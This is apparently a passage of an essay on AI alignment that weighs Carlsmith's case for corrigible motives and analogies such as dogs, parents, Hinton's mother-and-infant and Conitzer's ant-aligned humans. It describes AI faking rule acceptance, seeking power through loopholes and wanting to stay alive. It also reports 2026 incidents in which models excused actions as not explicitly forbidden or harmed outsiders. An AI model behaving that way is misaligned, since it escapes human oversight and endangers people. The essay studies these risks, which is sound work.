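Carlsmith thinks an AI's inhibitions can work even if they aren't quite human. He compares an AI that values honesty with one that values "schmonesty", a slightly different concept that leads to the same behaviour in training. Schmonesty will differ from honesty somewhere, but perhaps not in the cases that matter. Two honest people, Bob and Sally, also disagree about some bizarre hypothetical cases, but someone who trusts Sally to be honest in an unusual situation needn't expect Bob to lie in it.

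An honest person checks whether what she is about to say is a lie, and if it is, she doesn't say it, even if her honesty now will lead her to tell five lies later. She uses honesty to filter her own actions rather than to minimise the number of lies in the world. The type of motive matters because filtering requires a less accurate concept than maximising does. A program with a slightly odd concept of a cat can still recognise most new photographs of cats, but if someone asked it for the most cat-like image possible, the result might mostly reflect the oddities. An AI that rejects opportunities to seize power is doing something more like recognising cats than producing that image.

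A second reason is that an error in a filter need not lead an AI to seek power, whereas almost any long-term goal gives it some reason to want resources. The most "schmonest" possible action might be peculiar, but there is no particular reason for it to involve conquering anyone. Carlsmith says that people have offered arguments, though underdeveloped ones, that long-term goals are fragile, but he knows of none that corrigibility is fragile. An argument that corrigibility is fragile would have to show that a small change in an AI's rules for choosing, with no effect on its behaviour in training, would probably lead it to seize power later.

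Schwitzgebel (2026), in *Humble Superintelligence*, similarly proposes that superintelligent AI should be humble and cautious, and seek the approval of people and other AIs before it acts. A philosophy professor can know far more about Kant than her students and still allow that one of them might be right. Schwitzgebel also points out a danger in always doing what one judges best. If any one agent can bring about outcome A, then A will happen even if 99% of agents think B is better. An AI that held back in such cases would be safer than one that acted on its own conclusions, even if those conclusions were usually good.

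### The difficulties Carlsmith concedes

Carlsmith still wants some AIs to pursue long-term results when people ask for them, such as earning money over ten years. Any rule against seizing power then gets in the way of the task. He sees several ways for the rule to fail:

- The AI may find a route to power that the rule doesn't cover. If it won't lie, it may look for a way to take over without technically lying. Discussions of AI safety call this the "nearest unblocked neighbour", and it would be a problem even for an AI with excellent human ethics.
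- The rule may have the wrong weight. If it is too weak, the AI will break it when the stakes are high, and if it is too strong, the AI may be too cautious to be useful. Carlsmith thinks absolute prohibitions are a bad idea.
- The AI's picture of the world may change so much that its old concept of lying no longer applies clearly to anything.
- The AI may only pretend to accept the rule until it has a chance to break it.

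He also suspects that very capable minds may be strongly inclined to go their own way, which would make them hard to keep obedient.

*Giving AIs safe motivations* sets out his four-step plan for instilling such motives. Developers first get an AI to follow instructions where it has no opportunity to do serious harm, and then make sure it isn't faking. Next they ensure that its good behaviour carries over to situations where it could seize power. Finally, they write instructions that rule out seizing power. He is fairly optimistic about the last step, because sabotage or attacks on people would flagrantly break most reasonable instructions. Strange motives would make the middle steps harder, because people can't easily predict what an AI with such motives will do in a new situation.

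The incidents of 2026 cast doubt on this plan, because in several of them the models failed to refuse. GPT-6 Astra excused an action by saying that nobody had explicitly forbidden it, which looks very like the problem of unblocked neighbours. If Mythos 5 had any aversion to harming outsiders, it gave that aversion too little weight. These failures show that developers can't yet rely on models to refuse under pressure. They don't show that corrigibility is fragile in Carlsmith's sense, since neither model tried to take over anything larger than its task required.

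Carlsmith is mainly hopeful about AIs of intermediate ability, which people could still restrain and which could help with research on safer successors. He thinks it is extremely dangerous to rely on strange motives to restrain an AI much smarter than people, and he wants to avoid having to try. His reply weakens the claim that alien motives make catastrophe nearly certain, but he offers no assurance about the much larger gap in ability that the ant analogy describes.

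### Cases in which the stronger party is attached to the weaker

Four comparisons with kinder relationships between unequal parties support different conclusions, because the weaker party's influence comes from different places.

| Comparison | Who represents AI | Who shapes whom, and how | What it supports |
|---|---|---|---|
| People and dogs | The dog | People shape dogs by breeding and training | Makers can instil goodwill in a creature they control |
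| Ageing parents and grown children | The grown child | Parents shape children by raising them, with help from evolved instincts | Goodwill can last after the maker has become the weaker party |
| Mother and infant | The mother | Evolution shapes the mother, and the infant holds her attention by crying | A weak party can direct a strong one that already cares about it |
| Ants and ant-aligned humans | The humans | Imaginary ants set the humans' aims by unexplained means | Obedience may be of limited use to a party that doesn't know what to ask for |

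Dogs are probably the best evidence that deliberate selection can make another species fond of people, though the result is imperfect. A forum commenter writing as "random developer" observes that even the best-trained dog may have a moment of weakness and steal food. People can live with this because they remain in charge. They can lock food away, and breeders can stop breeding from dogs that bite. Dogs have never become more intelligent than their breeders, so the comparison suits today's AI much better than superintelligent AI.

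### Parents who grow old

Ageing parents become weaker than the children they raised, and many of those children look after them. *The AI welfare movement's uncertainty principle* notes that Claude's constitution makes a similar comparison, describing Anthropic's relationship with the model as having "analogies to parents raising a child".

Yudkowsky and Soares doubt that AI will treat us as its parents. In *Will AI treat us as its “parents”?*, they write that almost all mammals and birds care for their young, but the young later care for their parents in only a few species. They link human devotion to parents to how our ancestors lived. Children took many years to grow up, grown offspring often stayed to help the family, and grandparents passed on knowledge and looked after grandchildren. People who kept their parents alive therefore tended to have more surviving relatives, but none of this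 is likely to be true of AI.

This is good evidence that a created mind won't automatically be grateful to its creators. It is weaker evidence about what training can do, because nobody selected wolves or sparrows for kindness to their parents, whereas developers are trying to make AI care about people. Yudkowsky and Soares also object that an AI which did feel something like filial love might feel a distorted version of it. It might keep people alive against their will, or it might give the last generation a modestly comfortable home while preventing them from having children and taking the rest of the universe for itself.

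Even in ordinary families, parents can lose control over their lives to children who love them. A devoted son may take away his mother's car keys or move her into a nursing home that she hates. He may be right to, but she has less say over her life than before. So if AI did come to regard us as its parents, we might be safe from the kind of conquest Cortés carried out and still face Russell's gorilla problem of how to keep control over our own future.

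### Hinton's mother and infant

Geoffrey Hinton, who won a Nobel Prize for his work on neural networks, prefers an analogy in which AI is the mother and people are the baby. At a conference in Las Vegas in August 2025, he said that AI would soon want to stay alive and gain more control, and that companies should give it "maternal instincts". He said a mother and her baby are the only model we have of a less intelligent being controlling a more intelligent one (Rogelberg, 2025, *‘Godfather of AI’ says tech companies should imbue AI models*). Hinton expects most caring AIs to keep these instincts even if they could remove them, because they wouldn't want us to die. The same reasoning explains why Häggström's paperclip maximiser keeps its goal, though Hinton applies it to a much better goal.

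The comparison gives little guidance about how to build such an AI. Evolution made mothers responsive to their babies' crying, but people building AI would have to create that responsiveness themselves. Entrepreneur reports that Hinton didn't know how to create maternal instincts technically, and *Notes on technical alignment via human-like social drives* says that nobody yet knows what code would produce good social motives.

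Parental love isn't fully reliable even in people. The essay *What can we learn from parent-child alignment for AI?* calls it evolution's solution to a special case of the alignment problem, but adds that countless parents neglect or abuse their children. In February 2026, Hinton was still recommending that AI be designed to care for people as a mother does. A critic at TechCentral.ie objects that the metaphor is sexist because it treats care and self-sacrifice as feminine. Using fathers instead would avoid part of this objection but wouldn't change the engineering problem.

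Maternal love also changes the dilemma about likeness, because it is partial. A mother typically puts her own baby ahead of other people's. Partiality inherited from humans would be dangerous if AI favoured other AIs, but could protect us if it favoured humans. It might protect only some of us, though, because an AI devoted to one company's customers or one country's citizens could treat everyone else much as the conquerors treated the Incas.

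A baby's control is narrow, too. It can get its mother to feed it or pick it up, but it has no say in where the family lives or which vaccines it receives. That is acceptable partly because babies grow up and begin to decide for themselves. Hinton's comparison puts people in the baby's position but includes no account of how they would ever grow out of it.

### Conitzer's ants

In *What Would It Look Like to Align Humans with Ants?*, Conitzer assumes that ants have already made humans serve the ants' interests as the ants understand them. He tells the story through seven short fictional memoirs by ant-aligned humans, each serving the ants under different rules.

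In one memoir, a fungus is killing the ants. The humans can study the world freely and have identified the disease, but they may take only actions that an ant could recognise. They can steer an infected ant away from its colony and keep other ants from following it. They can't develop an antifungal drug, because ants have no concept of one. The fungus spreads and many colonies collapse, although the humans have obeyed every rule.

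The ants might do better to drop the rule, but they had a good reason for it. In another memoir, humans with more freedom and a strong desire to kill anteaters set up vast anteater farms. The humans release the anteaters beside ant colonies to enjoy spearing them, and sometimes an anteater eats many ants before it is killed. The ants couldn't have foreseen this, since they can't understand what an anteater farm is. Limiting the humans to familiar actions deprives the ants of help that could save them, but if they allow unfamiliar actions, they can't tell helpful ones like the drug from harmful ones like the farms.

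Conitzer also considers letting the humans work out what the ants would want if they understood everything. In his example, a council of humans decides that some ants would like to travel at nearly the speed of light to watch other colonies develop faster. But an ant that could have an opinion about this would hardly be an ant any more. If the council relies instead on its own view of what is good for ants, the ants are no longer directing it. None of the seven arrangements fully satisfies him, though he grants that people might settle for some of them.

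His ant example shows that shaping the stronger party's motives may not be enough if the weaker party can't judge what the stronger party does. For Carlsmith's proposal, this means an AI that takes only steps we understand could be safe and still fail to prevent disasters it knew how to stop. The example doesn't show that AI would disregard us, because it starts by assuming that the humans are aligned.

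Unlike the ants, people can agree to something without understanding how it works. A patient who knows no chemistry can agree to take an antifungal drug if she understands what it is for and has reason to trust her doctor. Conitzer's problem becomes serious for us only if a superintelligent AI has options whose purpose it can't explain to us. He thinks such options are likely, and he sees a sign that human understanding has limits in the fact that physicists still struggle to understand quantum physics intuitively after a century. But physicists can tell people who know no quantum physics what a laser does, so an AI might be able to tell us much about what its plans would do even if we could never understand how they worked.
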